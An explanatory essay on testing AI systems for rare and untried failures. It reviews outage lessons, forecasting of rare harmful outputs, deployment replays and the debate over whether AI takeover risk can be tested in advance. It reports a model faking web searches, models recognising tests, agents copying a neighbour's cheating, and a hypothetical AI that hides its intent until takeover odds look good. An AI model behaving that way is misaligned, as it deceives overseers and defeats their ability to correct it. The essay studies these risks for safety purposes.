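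Cloudflare's software releases already went first to its own employees and then to free customers, and an automatic system reversed them if measurements got worse. Its engineers have now built a tool, Snapstone, that packages a setting or data file and releases it in the same gradual way. Cloudflare planned to release any configuration change in stages, but it later reported that changes go out gradually "in most cases", so some fast paths remain.

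Services now fall back on the last good file where possible, as Cloudflare had planned. Amazon's engineers distrust fallbacks, but this one is fairly safe, because loading yesterday's file uses the same code as loading today's. Where there is no good file, each team has decided whether its service should let traffic through or block it.

Emergency access was a problem in both outages. Cloudflare protects its internal tools with its own products, so when the network failed, engineers lost some of the tools they needed to repair it. In November, many customers also could not log in to change their settings, because the login page used a Cloudflare service that had stopped working. Cloudflare has since built backup access to 18 key services, and more than 200 people practised using it in a drill on 7 April 2026.

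The company also turned its lessons into written rules, and AI reviewers check every change to its code against them. One rule allows the "unwrap" instruction, which stopped the company's software in November, only in tests and build scripts.

Cloudflare says the finished work would have prevented both outages. That is plausible, since the work was designed around them, but the company gives no figures for outages before and after. Such figures would not prove much yet. If a global outage happens about once a year on average, the chance of six months without one is e^−0.5, or 61 percent, even with no improvement. Counting the bad changes that the staged rollout stops would provide evidence sooner, because the count should grow weekly.

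### When the rehearsal causes the outage

A rehearsal can cause the failure it is meant to prevent. The database outages at OpenAI show that this risk is realistic. Planned maintenance in effect rehearses the loss of a machine, and it went wrong there three times.

A small rehearsal does little harm even if it exposes a broken backup. Suppose a backup is broken and nobody knows. Sending it 1 percent of traffic for ten minutes does as much harm as a full outage of 0.1 minutes. If the main system fails before anyone finds the fault, the outage might last four hours, or 240 minutes. On average, the rehearsal prevents more harm than it causes if the chance of that outage is greater than 1 in 2,400. Engineers can also choose when to run the rehearsal, have the right people present and stop it when they like.

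But some faults appear only at full scale, where a failed rehearsal harms every user. A test on 1 percent of traffic would not have revealed the capacity shortage of July 2026, nor would a small cluster have revealed the overload of December 2024. Operators can approach full scale in steps, such as 1, 10, 50 and 100 percent of traffic. They can also send copies of live requests to the backup and discard its replies, so that no user depends on it. If the assistant uses tools, they must block the backup's tool calls, or every email will be sent twice.

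The other response is to stop doing whatever caused the trouble. After November 2023, OpenAI suspended similar maintenance until further notice, and after June 2025, it turned off automatic daily updates on its GPU servers. Both were sensible while engineers looked for the cause. As a lasting policy, this would cause problems, because the work has to happen eventually and each postponement makes it larger and less familiar. OpenAI seems to have recognized this, since it also planned scheduled updates and regular recovery drills.

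Some actions should never be rehearsed on live systems or data. For example, a test of whether an assistant recovers from losing its users' stored data should delete a copy restored from backup, not the original. Restoring the copy also tests the backups.

### An inventory for one assistant

The tables below are an illustration, with an imaginary assistant and made-up numbers. The assistant reads files, sends email and books travel for a company's staff, and has been in service for 90 days.

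| Part | Empty | Full | Over-full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window (text the model can take in at once) | An attachment with no message | 200,000 tokens | A tool returns a file that doesn't fit |
| Stored memory about a user | New user, no notes | 1,000 notes | Note 1,001 |
| Task queue | Nothing waiting | 500 tasks | Task 501 |
| Usage limits | Account with no limit on record | Last permitted request | Limit reached halfway through a task |
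| Content filter | Blank reply to check | Longest text it accepts | Reply one token longer |
| Backup model | No traffic for weeks | All normal traffic | Peak traffic plus repeated requests |
| Shutdown procedure | No tasks running | 50 tasks, the maximum | Control servers too busy to take the command |

For each part, the operator then notes what has never happened, how far the system has gone, and how to take it further:

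| Part | First-use event | Longest run so far | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | Software trims an old conversation | 140,000 tokens | Set the limit to 2,000 tokens, exceed it, and check that the safety instructions survive; repeat once at 200,000 |
| Stored memory | A user deletes everything | 310 notes | Load 999 notes, add three, delete all, then ask a question |
| Task queue | Restart with tasks waiting | 60 tasks; 9 days without a restart | Submit 501 tasks, stop the server midway, and check that no email goes out twice |
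| Usage limits | Monthly reset during a task | 70% of the limit | Allow three tool calls for a task that needs four; move the clock past month-end |
| Content filter | Filter doesn't respond | No interruption in 90 days | Disconnect it and check that replies wait instead of going out unfiltered |
| Backup model | Main model fails during a tool call | 5% of traffic for 20 minutes | Raise its share in steps to 100% for an hour |
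| Shutdown procedure | Stop during a booking | Never used | On a copy, start 50 tasks, overload the control servers, stop everything, restart, and check that no task resumes |

The shutdown procedure is the first path to rehearse, because nobody has used it and operators will want it most when the rest of the system is malfunctioning, as happened at OpenAI in December 2024.

Testing each part separately can still miss faults caused by how the parts interact. Suppose the backup model's context window holds only 128,000 tokens. The longest conversation so far, at 140,000 tokens, fits the main model but not the backup, so it would fail when the system switched models, even if both had passed every test in the tables. If each of the seven parts can be empty, in normal use, full or over-full, there are 21 pairs of parts with 16 combinations each, or 336 combinations in all. One test can cover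 21 of these at once, so about two dozen well-chosen tests are enough to cover them all.

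## How AI models behave in conditions they have not met

An operator can list the parts of the software around a model and push each one to its limit, but cannot do the same for the model itself. A neural network carries out almost the same sequence of multiplications and additions for every request, with different numbers, so a single "hello" runs nearly all of its code. To find a model's dormant failures, testers have to identify inputs and situations that nobody has tried.

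### Counting active neurons

*DeepXplore* (2017) proposed neuron coverage as a substitute for line coverage. Each neuron in a network outputs a number, and it counts as covered if that number passes a chosen threshold in at least one test:

neuron coverage = neurons activated by at least one test ÷ all neurons

Processing one image runs essentially every line of an image classifier's code, but a standard set of 10,000 test images of handwritten digits activated only 57.7, 76.4 and 83.6 percent of the neurons in three networks. The share of neurons activated can therefore at least be used to distinguish a small set of tests from a large one.

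Later measures came closer to the idea of an operating regime. One records the range of outputs that each neuron produced during training, then checks how much of that range the tests cover and whether any test goes beyond it. Another scores how much an input differs from the training data. But *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that higher coverage correlated only weakly with a network's resistance to misleading inputs.

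The results for language models are no better. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested several of these coverage measures on models that included BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA. Inputs that caused errors raised coverage by only 0.32 percent more than inputs with random noise, so the measures mostly detected that an input was new. Using coverage to guide a search for failures increased the number found by 3.35 or 4.56 percent (the paper gives both figures). The measures were more useful for judging whether a set of tests was varied, and did so correctly in 26 of 33 configurations.

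Neuron coverage has the same weakness as line coverage. Ordinary text may activate every neuron at some point without activating the unusual combination that causes a failure. Much recent work therefore estimates how often a model misbehaves instead of tracking neuron activation.

### Forecasting from the riskiest queries so far

A language model's answers vary at random. It may refuse a dangerous request 9,999 times and comply once, so a single refusal gives little idea of how close it came to complying. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, therefore measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one answer to it shows the behaviour in question. They then forecast the riskiest query among many more than they have tested:

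1. They draw between 100 and 1,000 queries from the same source as the queries the model will meet in use, and find the elicitation probability p of each.
2. They convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which is higher for riskier queries.
3. They take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. The statistical theory of extreme values suggests that these points should lie close to a straight line.
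4. They fit the line and extend it to a share of 1 in n, where n is the number of queries in use. Converting the score back into a probability gives the forecast.

On such a line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies ln p by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a chance of 10^−6 and the riskiest in 1,000 has a chance of 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and it shrinks by a third again at each further step:

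| Queries | Exponent | Chance for the riskiest query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 1 in 464 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1 in 60 (forecast) |

A developer who sent each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see no failure. But a set of 100,000 queries should include one that produces the failure about once in 60 attempts.

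The same line gives the chance of at least one failure across all the queries, which can be high even if each query is unlikely to cause one. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63 percent.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. Using up to 1,000 requests, they forecast the chance that the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 requests would get such instructions from each of four Claude models. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true chance 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast 90,000. Overall, they report useful forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested.

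The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72 percent, the other 28 percent must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

To save computing time, most of these experiments measured the chance of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, which researchers can calculate without generating an answer. In a smaller test, they sampled at least 100 real answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each request. In 75 percent of cases, the method correctly forecast whether the riskiest request would succeed more than half the time.

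The researchers also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under thousands of different standing instructions. Forecasts of its highest probability of choosing the bad option were off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 when no instruction in the evaluation had made the bad option the more likely choice, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

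### When the line is too low

The forecast depends on the riskiest queries in use being more extreme versions of the riskiest ones in the test. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) examined what happens when they are of a different kind. In one experiment, they told a model to keep a password secret and gave it prompts that tried to extract the password. Only 0.32 percent of the prompts had endings that an algorithm had optimised against the model. A test set of 44 prompts has an 87 percent chance of containing none of these, while the 891 prompts that stood for real use nearly always contained some. When the test set contains none, a line through its scores describes only the ordinary prompts, and the forecast is too low.

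Schwarzer and Niekum took conversations marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of real users' chats, and forecast the highest chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. This forecast was also too low, for all eleven models they tried.

Their remedy is to train the model until its riskiest scores fall on a line. In the password experiment, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and lowered the highest risk. But without a safeguard against rising risk, the training made the model's failures easier to predict partly by making them more likely. The highest chance of a leak rose from about 11 percent to over 50 percent. The researchers have tried the method only on models with up to 8 billion parameters, and mostly on artificial tasks.

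No version of this forecast would have found the 787's fault. An aircraft that operators always switch off within 30 days has zero chance of reaching the overflow. A chance of zero scores minus infinity, so there would have been no points to fit a line to.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

If queries in use differ from queries in tests, developers can test with real ones. OpenAI did this in work it published in July 2026. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

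1. They pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit looks through the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Another model counts the known kinds, and these rates become the forecast.
5. After the release, they take the same measurements on real conversations and compare.

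They applied this simulation to four releases of GPT-5 models, using about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. When a rate changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84 percent of the time. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that made earlier models misbehave, cover only some of these categories. In those categories, the tests predicted the direction correctly 54 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the simulation.

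For GPT-5.4, though, simply assuming the previous model's rates worked about as well. Williams and colleagues had preregistered the prediction that their method would beat this cruder forecast. It did so in 11 of 20 categories but not on average, partly because many rates had hardly changed and partly because the simulation has a fixed bias, which mattered most in those categories. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half, the simulation was closer in 8. The method is therefore most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one, which is also when a developer has most reason to run it.

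The simulation's largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated software and the real service. Without those differences, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The method was better at detecting the behaviour than at predicting its rate. Williams and colleagues ran the audit on GPT-5.1, the first model to show calculator hacking, and found that the audit would have revealed the problem before release.

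Replaying real conversations also reduces a problem peculiar to AI models, which can often tell when they are being tested and may then behave differently. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to label transcripts as tests or real use, it labelled at least 98.9 percent of transcripts from ordinary tests as tests, but only 5.4 percent of real conversations. For the simulated conversations, the rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones. Good results in tests that a model recognises may therefore not show how it behaves with users.

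Williams and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The simulation covers one reply at a time and leaves out business customers, programmers who connect their own software, and any conversation with an attached file. The model that grades the replies can make mistakes, and some deception may be visible only if the new model's written reasoning is honest. Past conversations may also differ from future ones.

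Their last limit is size. They note that a simulation of one million conversations is unlikely to contain a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million. The chance that it appears at least once is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 = 1 − e^−0.1 = 9.5 percent

If a failure occurs in one of every 10 million conversations, testers would need about 30 million conversations to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it, by the rule of three. A service with 100 million conversations a day would produce the failure about ten times a day.

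Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried the method with WildChat, whose chats date from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is still small enough to separate common failures from rare ones.

### Chances too small to sample

Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that if a failure is much rarer than 1 in n, a sample of n will almost always contain none. The sample then looks the same whether the chance of failure is 1 in 10 billion or 10 billion times smaller.

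Importance sampling is the usual way round this. Testers draw from a rigged source in which failures are common, and then give each failure less weight to correct for the rigging. Suppose one input in a million makes a model fail, and the rigged source supplies that input one time in ten. It is then 100,000 times too common, so each failure counts as 1/100,000. A sample of 1,000 should contain about 100 failures:

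100 × 1/100,000 ÷ 1,000 = 1 in a million

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on school arithmetic problems with varied names and numbers. The mistakes clustered on particular values. In one problem, about 82 percent of the errors by OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b came when a certain fraction was 2/7. The model correctly worked out that it needed two sevenths of 84, but calculated this as 12 instead of 24. A tester who tried only the smallest and largest values would have missed this failure, because 2/7 doesn't look like a limit.

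Kim and colleagues' procedure starts with random versions of a problem, finds which values appear in the failures and samples those values more often in the next round. In the best case it needed 156 times fewer runs than random sampling. But if the early rounds contain no failures, the procedure has no basis for choosing which values to sample more often. Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and problem that had produced too few failures.

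In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) adjust a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, without changing the question. With 500 samples, they could estimate chances of about 1 in 10,000. They also found that innocent rewording can change the risk enormously. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated the chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B at about 1 in 8 million, but at 28 percent for the riskiest of 25 paraphrases. Their check used 10,000 ordinary samples per question, which is plenty to confirm the second figure but far too few to confirm the first. A low estimate for one wording is therefore poor evidence about the risk when another user words the request differently.

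Another approach, multilevel splitting, breaks a rare event into stages. A chance of one in a billion is the same as nine successive chances of one in ten. At each stage, testers keep the tenth of cases that came closest to failing and generate variations of them. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) did this with a model's internal activity instead of its input text, though some of the activity they generated may not correspond to any real text. On the rarest events, methods that searched for failing inputs often found none and gave an estimate of zero. An older method by Wu and Hilton tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's estimates were less biased but more scattered.

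In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) applied splitting to commercial models whose answers were all they could see. They estimated the chance of a reply reaching 20,000 tokens at about 1 in 76 for GPT-5.4 and 1 in 3,000 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their prompts were strings of tokens from a small model's vocabulary, not real requests, and using a different small model changed some estimates for other systems by up to a factor of 100. The figures are therefore useful for comparing models but are not the rates users would see.

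| Work | Rarest chances tested | Models | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | About 1 in 10,000 | Three small models | Standard error of about 1 percent of the estimate |
| Angell and colleagues | About 1 in 10,000 | Five small open models | Mostly agreed with 10,000 ordinary samples |
| Eshra and colleagues | About 1 in 4,000 | Ten open models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Agreed with direct sampling in four checks; the rarest estimates are unchecked |
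| Parulekar and Liu | 1 in a billion | Experimental models with one to four layers | Widely scattered; the true values are themselves uncertain by about half |

On models that people use, researchers have checked estimates of rare failures only down to a rate of about 1 in 10,000. At that rate, a service that answers a billion requests a day would fail 100,000 times. Researchers have checked estimates of much rarer events only on models too small to be useful.

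### Known use and new kinds of use

If a failure happens once in 10 million ordinary conversations, more samples, a better forecast or a source altered to produce it more often can help find it. A failure that needs a kind of use nobody has tried is a different problem, because the source of the samples never produces it. Importance sampling can correct for a condition that appears too often in a sample, but it can't supply one that has no chance of appearing, such as a 249th day of continuous power in the Boeing 787 fleet.

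People often put a new AI model to new kinds of use as soon as it is released. They give a more capable model longer jobs, more tools and less supervision than its predecessor had. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence of robustness to "any step-changes in model affordances", meaning sudden changes in what a model can do.

An operator can still notice when use leaves the sampled range by keeping a record of the longest conversation so far, the most tool calls in one task and the largest number of agents that have worked together. These maximums are like the largest value that Ariane 4's software had handled. Once use exceeds any of them, the earlier estimates may no longer apply. Long conversations, tasks with many tool calls and groups of agents have each already produced failures that short tests of a single model would miss.

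### Very long conversations

In February 2023, Microsoft gave a limited group of users a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, and some of them soon reported hostile and bizarre replies. Microsoft explained in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* (2023) that sessions of 15 or more questions could make the chatbot repetitive or provoke it to reply in a tone its designers had not intended. Two days later, the company limited each conversation to five exchanges before the user had to start a new one. Like the scheduled power-downs of the 787, this avoided the trigger without fixing the fault. Microsoft raised the limit in steps over the following months.

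More than two years later, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) described a similar weakness. ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges, and parts of its safety training could degrade as a conversation grew longer. It might correctly suggest a crisis line when a user first mentioned suicide, but after many more messages give an answer that broke its own rules.

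OpenAI's replay method only partly tests how a new model behaves in long conversations. It includes any long conversations users had with the old model, but the old model wrote all the earlier replies. If a new model drifts a little further with each of its own replies, the simulation captures only the last step. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several replies. That may be because most conversations are short, in which case the result is weak evidence about the longest ones.

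### Long unattended tasks

If an agent makes a serious mistake in 1 of every 1,000 tool calls, a task with 10 calls goes wrong about 1 percent of the time, and a task with 500 calls about 39 percent. This calculation assumes that the 500th call is no riskier than the first, and short tests can't show whether that is true.

Backlund and Petersson (2025) tested agents over long periods in *Vending-Bench*, a simulation in which a model runs a vending machine business by ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. The best models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it misread a delivery schedule, forgot its orders or fell into a spiral from which it rarely recovered. These breakdowns did not coincide with the model's context window filling up, so a test at that obvious limit would not have found them. Today's models can handle much longer tasks, but people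 also give them longer ones.

Replaying a long task is harder than replaying a chat because the agent's actions depend on files and services that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff and had another model imitate the tools' responses. They gave the imitator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A model asked to pick out the real session chose the imitation 11.6 percent of the time when the imitator lacked these resources and 49.5 percent of the time when it had them, which is about what guessing would give.

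Reproducing the original failures, such as a lost connection, may be especially important because Williams and colleagues say unexpected tool failures often lead a model to misbehave. The agent would never encounter these failures in a simulation where every tool works.

### Large groups of agents

Agents that work together can also influence each other. Sumer Vaid reported in November 2026 that 44 percent of AI agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of those without one.

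Testing agents one at a time could therefore badly underestimate the problem. It would also make failures look independent, as engineers assume they are when they count identical backup units as separate protection.

A tester might be able to trigger this behaviour without a large group, by showing one agent a teammate's cheat. But the tester has to think of doing this, and a test on one agent can't measure how far the cheating spreads. As a rough illustration, suppose each cheat reaches a fixed number of new agents and 44 percent of them copy it. If that number is two, each cheat leads to 0.88 more on average and the cheating dies out, but if it is three, each leads to 1.32 more and the cheating keeps growing. A small, sparsely connected test group could therefore look safe even if cheating would spread through the full network.

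## Whether the most dangerous conditions for AI can be tested in advance

Researchers can test how cheating spreads among agents by building a larger group, and if it behaves badly, they can shut it down, fix it and try again. Some people who study AI risk argue that this approach doesn't work for one condition, the point at which an AI could take control from humanity if it tried. Any test before that point happens under different conditions, and a failure after it may leave nobody able to run another test.

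The best-known advocate of this argument is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he wrote that alignment, the task of giving an AI goals that are safe for people, has to succeed on the "first critical try". He and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, developed the argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024) places the first critical try at the point when an AI first has a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if it tried. From then on, people's safety depends on whether the AI chooses to use that ability.

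### The argument step by step

1. At some point, an AI or a group of AIs will be able to take power from people if it tries.
2. No earlier AI will have faced that choice. All the good behaviour on record will come from systems that had no such opportunity.
3. If an AI then makes the wrong choice, people may be unable to correct it and try again.
4. What people can learn from weaker systems will not be enough to make the right choice likely.

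*A Closer Look at Before and After*, a page in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of a co-worker called Bob. Before making Bob dictator of a country, people could try him as mock dictator of a town. But Bob would know that the townspeople were watching and could still remove him, so his good conduct there would be weak evidence of what he would do with an army. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* calls this the King Lear problem, after the king who had to judge his daughters before he gave them power.

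Steps 1 to 3 don't show that disaster is likely. Carlsmith points out that a first sip from a bottle of water is also a critical try, since someone who wrongly assumes the water isn't poisoned won't learn from the mistake. People don't worry about this because they have excellent reason to think the water is safe. Engineers also landed people on the Moon at the first attempt, after practising in less dangerous conditions that were similar enough. Step 4 is the claim that this kind of practice won't be possible with AI, and most of the disagreement is about that step.

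Carlsmith also separates four versions of step 1:

| Who could take power | What would have to go wrong | Can people stop the situation from arising? |
|---|---|---|
| One AI alone | That AI tries | Yes, if the rest of the world stays strong enough |
| Several AIs that can coordinate | They all join the attempt | Harder, because people may need some AIs to restrain others |
| Several AIs acting separately within a short time | They all seek power in that time | Harder still, because cutting communication between them isn't enough |
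| Several AIs acting separately over a long time | They all seek power at some point | Easier than with a short time, because people can correct each case |

The version with one AI assumes the most about what a single system will be able to do, and Carlsmith doesn't think it is inevitable. But he thinks some group of AIs will probably reach the second condition if development continues unabated. He adds that the ability to take over is a matter of degree, so there may be no identifiable first moment when AIs could do it, and people won't necessarily know when they can.

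### Whether small steps are enough

Collier (2025), in *More Was Possible*, a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for Asterisk magazine, argues that if AI improves continuously, people will have more than one chance to make it safe. Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, takes a similar view in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). He expects AI to pass the human level in different skills at different times, while people use AI to strengthen their own defences.

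In Barak's version of the story, many generations of Bob start as interns, become managers, and perhaps run a real town and then a province before anyone gives them a country. To get that far undetected, they would all have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. Barak thinks this is very unlikely. If alignment fails, he expects a series of growing failures, so that people will have "had many shots and missed them all".

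In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Harms (2025), a researcher at MIRI, agrees that a long period with weaker AIs would help, but regards failures in that period as practice for the real attempt rather than extra attempts. A commenter on Barak's post writes that moving smoothly from one regime to the other does not remove "the need to generalize across them".

The 787 gives this reply some support, since the plane's counter rose evenly and gave no sign of trouble before it overflowed. A commenter on Barak's post describes how an AI could behave similarly. If the AI's estimate of its chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and it acts when the estimate reaches 23 percent, observers see nothing wrong for 22 days.

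Barak answers that an AI with bad motives would probably want other things besides world domination, and would misbehave in smaller ways long before it could take over. It would also exist in many copies, and people would catch some of them. One of his co-authors disagreed in the same discussion. The co-author expected the observed rate of misbehaviour to fall to zero, which would look like progress, as models get better at recognising tests and developers train them against the misbehaviour they see.

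A quantity that people track can also grow smoothly while something less visible changes. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes Castle Bravo, a 1954 American nuclear test that yielded 15 megatons instead of the 6 its designers expected. The main novelty was the fuel rather than the size, since the United States had already exploded a 10-megaton device in 1952. Much of the fuel was a form of lithium that the designers wrongly expected to stay inert.

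*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, May 2026) returns to the argument with more examples of this kind. One is the Mars Observer, a spacecraft that NASA lost in 1993 after an 11-month flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that vapour from its fuel and oxidiser leaked past a valve throughout the flight, collected in the pipes and exploded when the engine restarted. A vacuum chamber on Earth could not reproduce 11 months of weightlessness. Like the 787's failure, this one appeared only after a long period of operation, but testers could not have triggered it early by setting a counter forward.

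These examples show that careful engineers can fail in new conditions, but not how often they do. Barak complains that the book leaves out the reactors and spacecraft that worked. Another commenter points out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. New conditions are dangerous only if they differ in a way that affects the system, as running time affected the counter. With AI, there is a specific reason to expect such a difference, because an AI that wants power has more reason to act once it can win. But Carlsmith notes that AIs might not want power by default.

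Both sides accept that experiments on weaker systems are useful, but they disagree about how much the results carry over to stronger ones. That is hard to settle, and critics say the book's position can't be tested at all. *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* discusses the charge that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no theory that data could prove wrong. When Barak asked what evidence would change their minds, one commenter suggested near-zero failure rates on today's safety tests, or a full explanation of how the small 2019 model GPT-2 Small works, but admitted that even this probably wouldn't change their overall view. The charge is fair, though the book's position could be true even if it can't be tested yet.

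The argument also supports different conclusions at different levels of confidence. *A reply to MacAskill on "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* defends the book by arguing that even people who are 90 percent sure of a good outcome are accepting a double-digit chance of ruin. The philosopher William MacAskill answered that the book doesn't argue for a 10 percent chance. He is right, because the book treats disaster as nearly certain. Steps 1 to 3 are enough to make a 10 percent chance alarming, but showing that disaster is nearly certain requires a strong form of step 4 and separate reasons to think that AIs will want power.

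### Setting a counter and faking an opportunity

Setting the 787's counter forward works as a test because the generator control unit runs the same code on a bench as in flight, and it has few other values that could be inconsistent with the false count. A failure on the bench harms nobody, and the engineer can repeat the test after every repair.

For a model's motives, the nearest equivalent of the counter is probably the model's own estimate of its chance of success. The commenter with the 23 percent example considers deceiving the model into raising this estimate. If testers add 5 points, the AI acts on day 18, when its real chance is 18 percent. Catching it then would be valuable, but the test carries an 18 percent risk of a takeover. If testers added the same 5 points to the estimate of an AI that waits until it is 95 percent sure, it would act when its real chance was 90 percent.

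The test is therefore safe only if the AI's real chance of success is close to zero and the testers create almost all of its confidence. Testers can meet both conditions with a weak model in an isolated simulation. But according to the book's supplement, an AI that sees real options will be too capable to be fooled by false ones. As a model becomes more capable, its real chance of success rises and it becomes harder to fool.

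Testers could try to avoid the second problem by changing the estimate directly, inside the network. This would be the closest match to setting the counter, but a model's estimate may not be stored in any one place. The estimate also has to fit with everything else the model has read and remembered. An artificial state that doesn't fit can make the model look safer or more dangerous than it is. According to the supplement, a good theory of how an AI thinks would help testers create the right state, but that theory would be untested on a more capable AI.

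A failed test and a passed test are also worth different amounts. If a model seizes a fake opportunity, that is serious evidence of a bad motive, although the model may have been playing along with what it took for fiction. If it declines, the result depends on how likely the fake was to fool it. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model would seize a real opportunity, and that a model of this kind would take the fake one only 20 percent of the time, because it usually recognises the test. A safe model always declines. After one refusal, the chance that the model is dangerous is still:

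(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9) = 8.2 percent

If the fake would fool a dangerous model 95 percent of the time, one refusal would cut the chance that the model is dangerous to about 0.6 percent. Repeating the weaker test 20 times would also help a lot if each attempt had an independent chance of fooling the model. But if the same clue reveals the test every time, 20 refusals provide hardly more evidence than one. Testers should therefore measure how often models recognise a test as well as how often they pass it.

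OpenAI's replays of old conversations seldom looked like tests to a model, but OpenAI had real conversations to start from. Nobody has a record of an AI with a genuine chance to take over, so testers would have to invent the situation and would have no real example to compare it with.

Fake opportunities to misbehave are still worth offering to AI models, particularly the exact model a company is about to release. These tests are most informative while people can understand what the model did. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that people could still do so with the models of the time by reading their work directly, but he expected this to become unreliable once models were smarter than their overseers. Models may reach that point well before they could take over, in which case researchers could test ways of overseeing them and try again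 if those failed.

### Many systems and a common trigger

If taking power requires many AIs to act together, people are safer when those AIs come from different companies and have different histories. Barak thinks that with several companies and many copies of each model, people would discover some attempts early. Carlsmith adds that AIs may be unable to coordinate if people control their communication channels.

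Copies of one model share its faults, as the four generator units did. Using different models is a better safeguard, but they aren't fully independent either, because companies train them on much of the same text with similar methods. Carlsmith also describes events that could affect many systems at once, such as a war or a natural disaster that makes a bid for power more likely to succeed. One AI's visible attempt could have the same effect on others. Like a calendar date, such an event could trigger failures in many systems together, but nobody can look up in advance when it will happen.

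Yudkowsky replies more generally that a plan in which AIs police each other is itself something people would have to get right the first time. He also expects superintelligent AIs to strike a bargain that leaves people out. That prediction is hard to check, but researchers can already test whether different models report each other's misconduct when little is at stake. The experiments in which agents copied a neighbour's cheating are a reason not to assume that models will report it.

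### Keeping AI out of that condition

Carlsmith's proposal for AI works like the 787's scheduled power-downs. He would arrange the world so that no single system can ever take over, by spreading power widely, improving defences, and relying where possible on tools whose behaviour people can verify. If a system then failed, people could still correct the failure, and step 3 would no longer apply to that system.

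The mechanism for correcting a system can fail too. One of Yudkowsky's examples is the Viking 1 lander, which NASA designed to accept software updates from Earth. In November 1982, an update meant to protect its battery overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, so the lander could no longer receive an update to repair it. People who rely on being able to shut down or retrain an AI should therefore have more than one way to do it.

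This protection also gets weaker as people depend more on AI. Barak is optimistic about gradual progress, but accepts that once models are part of most infrastructure, they could cause damage "up to an extinction level event" if they all turned malicious at once. Carlsmith notes that if people deploy a model because they believe it can't do some dangerous thing, the deployment is a critical try for that belief. Such beliefs are easier to test than a model's motives, because testers can ask the model to attempt the task. However, a model that recognises the test might hold back.

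A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that an AI's first takeover attempt would also be untested and might well fail. But people have to succeed with every later generation of AI as well. If each new generation had a 5 percent chance of an irreversible failure, the chance of at least one such failure in 20 generations would be 64 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that companies should stop building more capable AI, which would be the most complete way to avoid the dangerous conditions.

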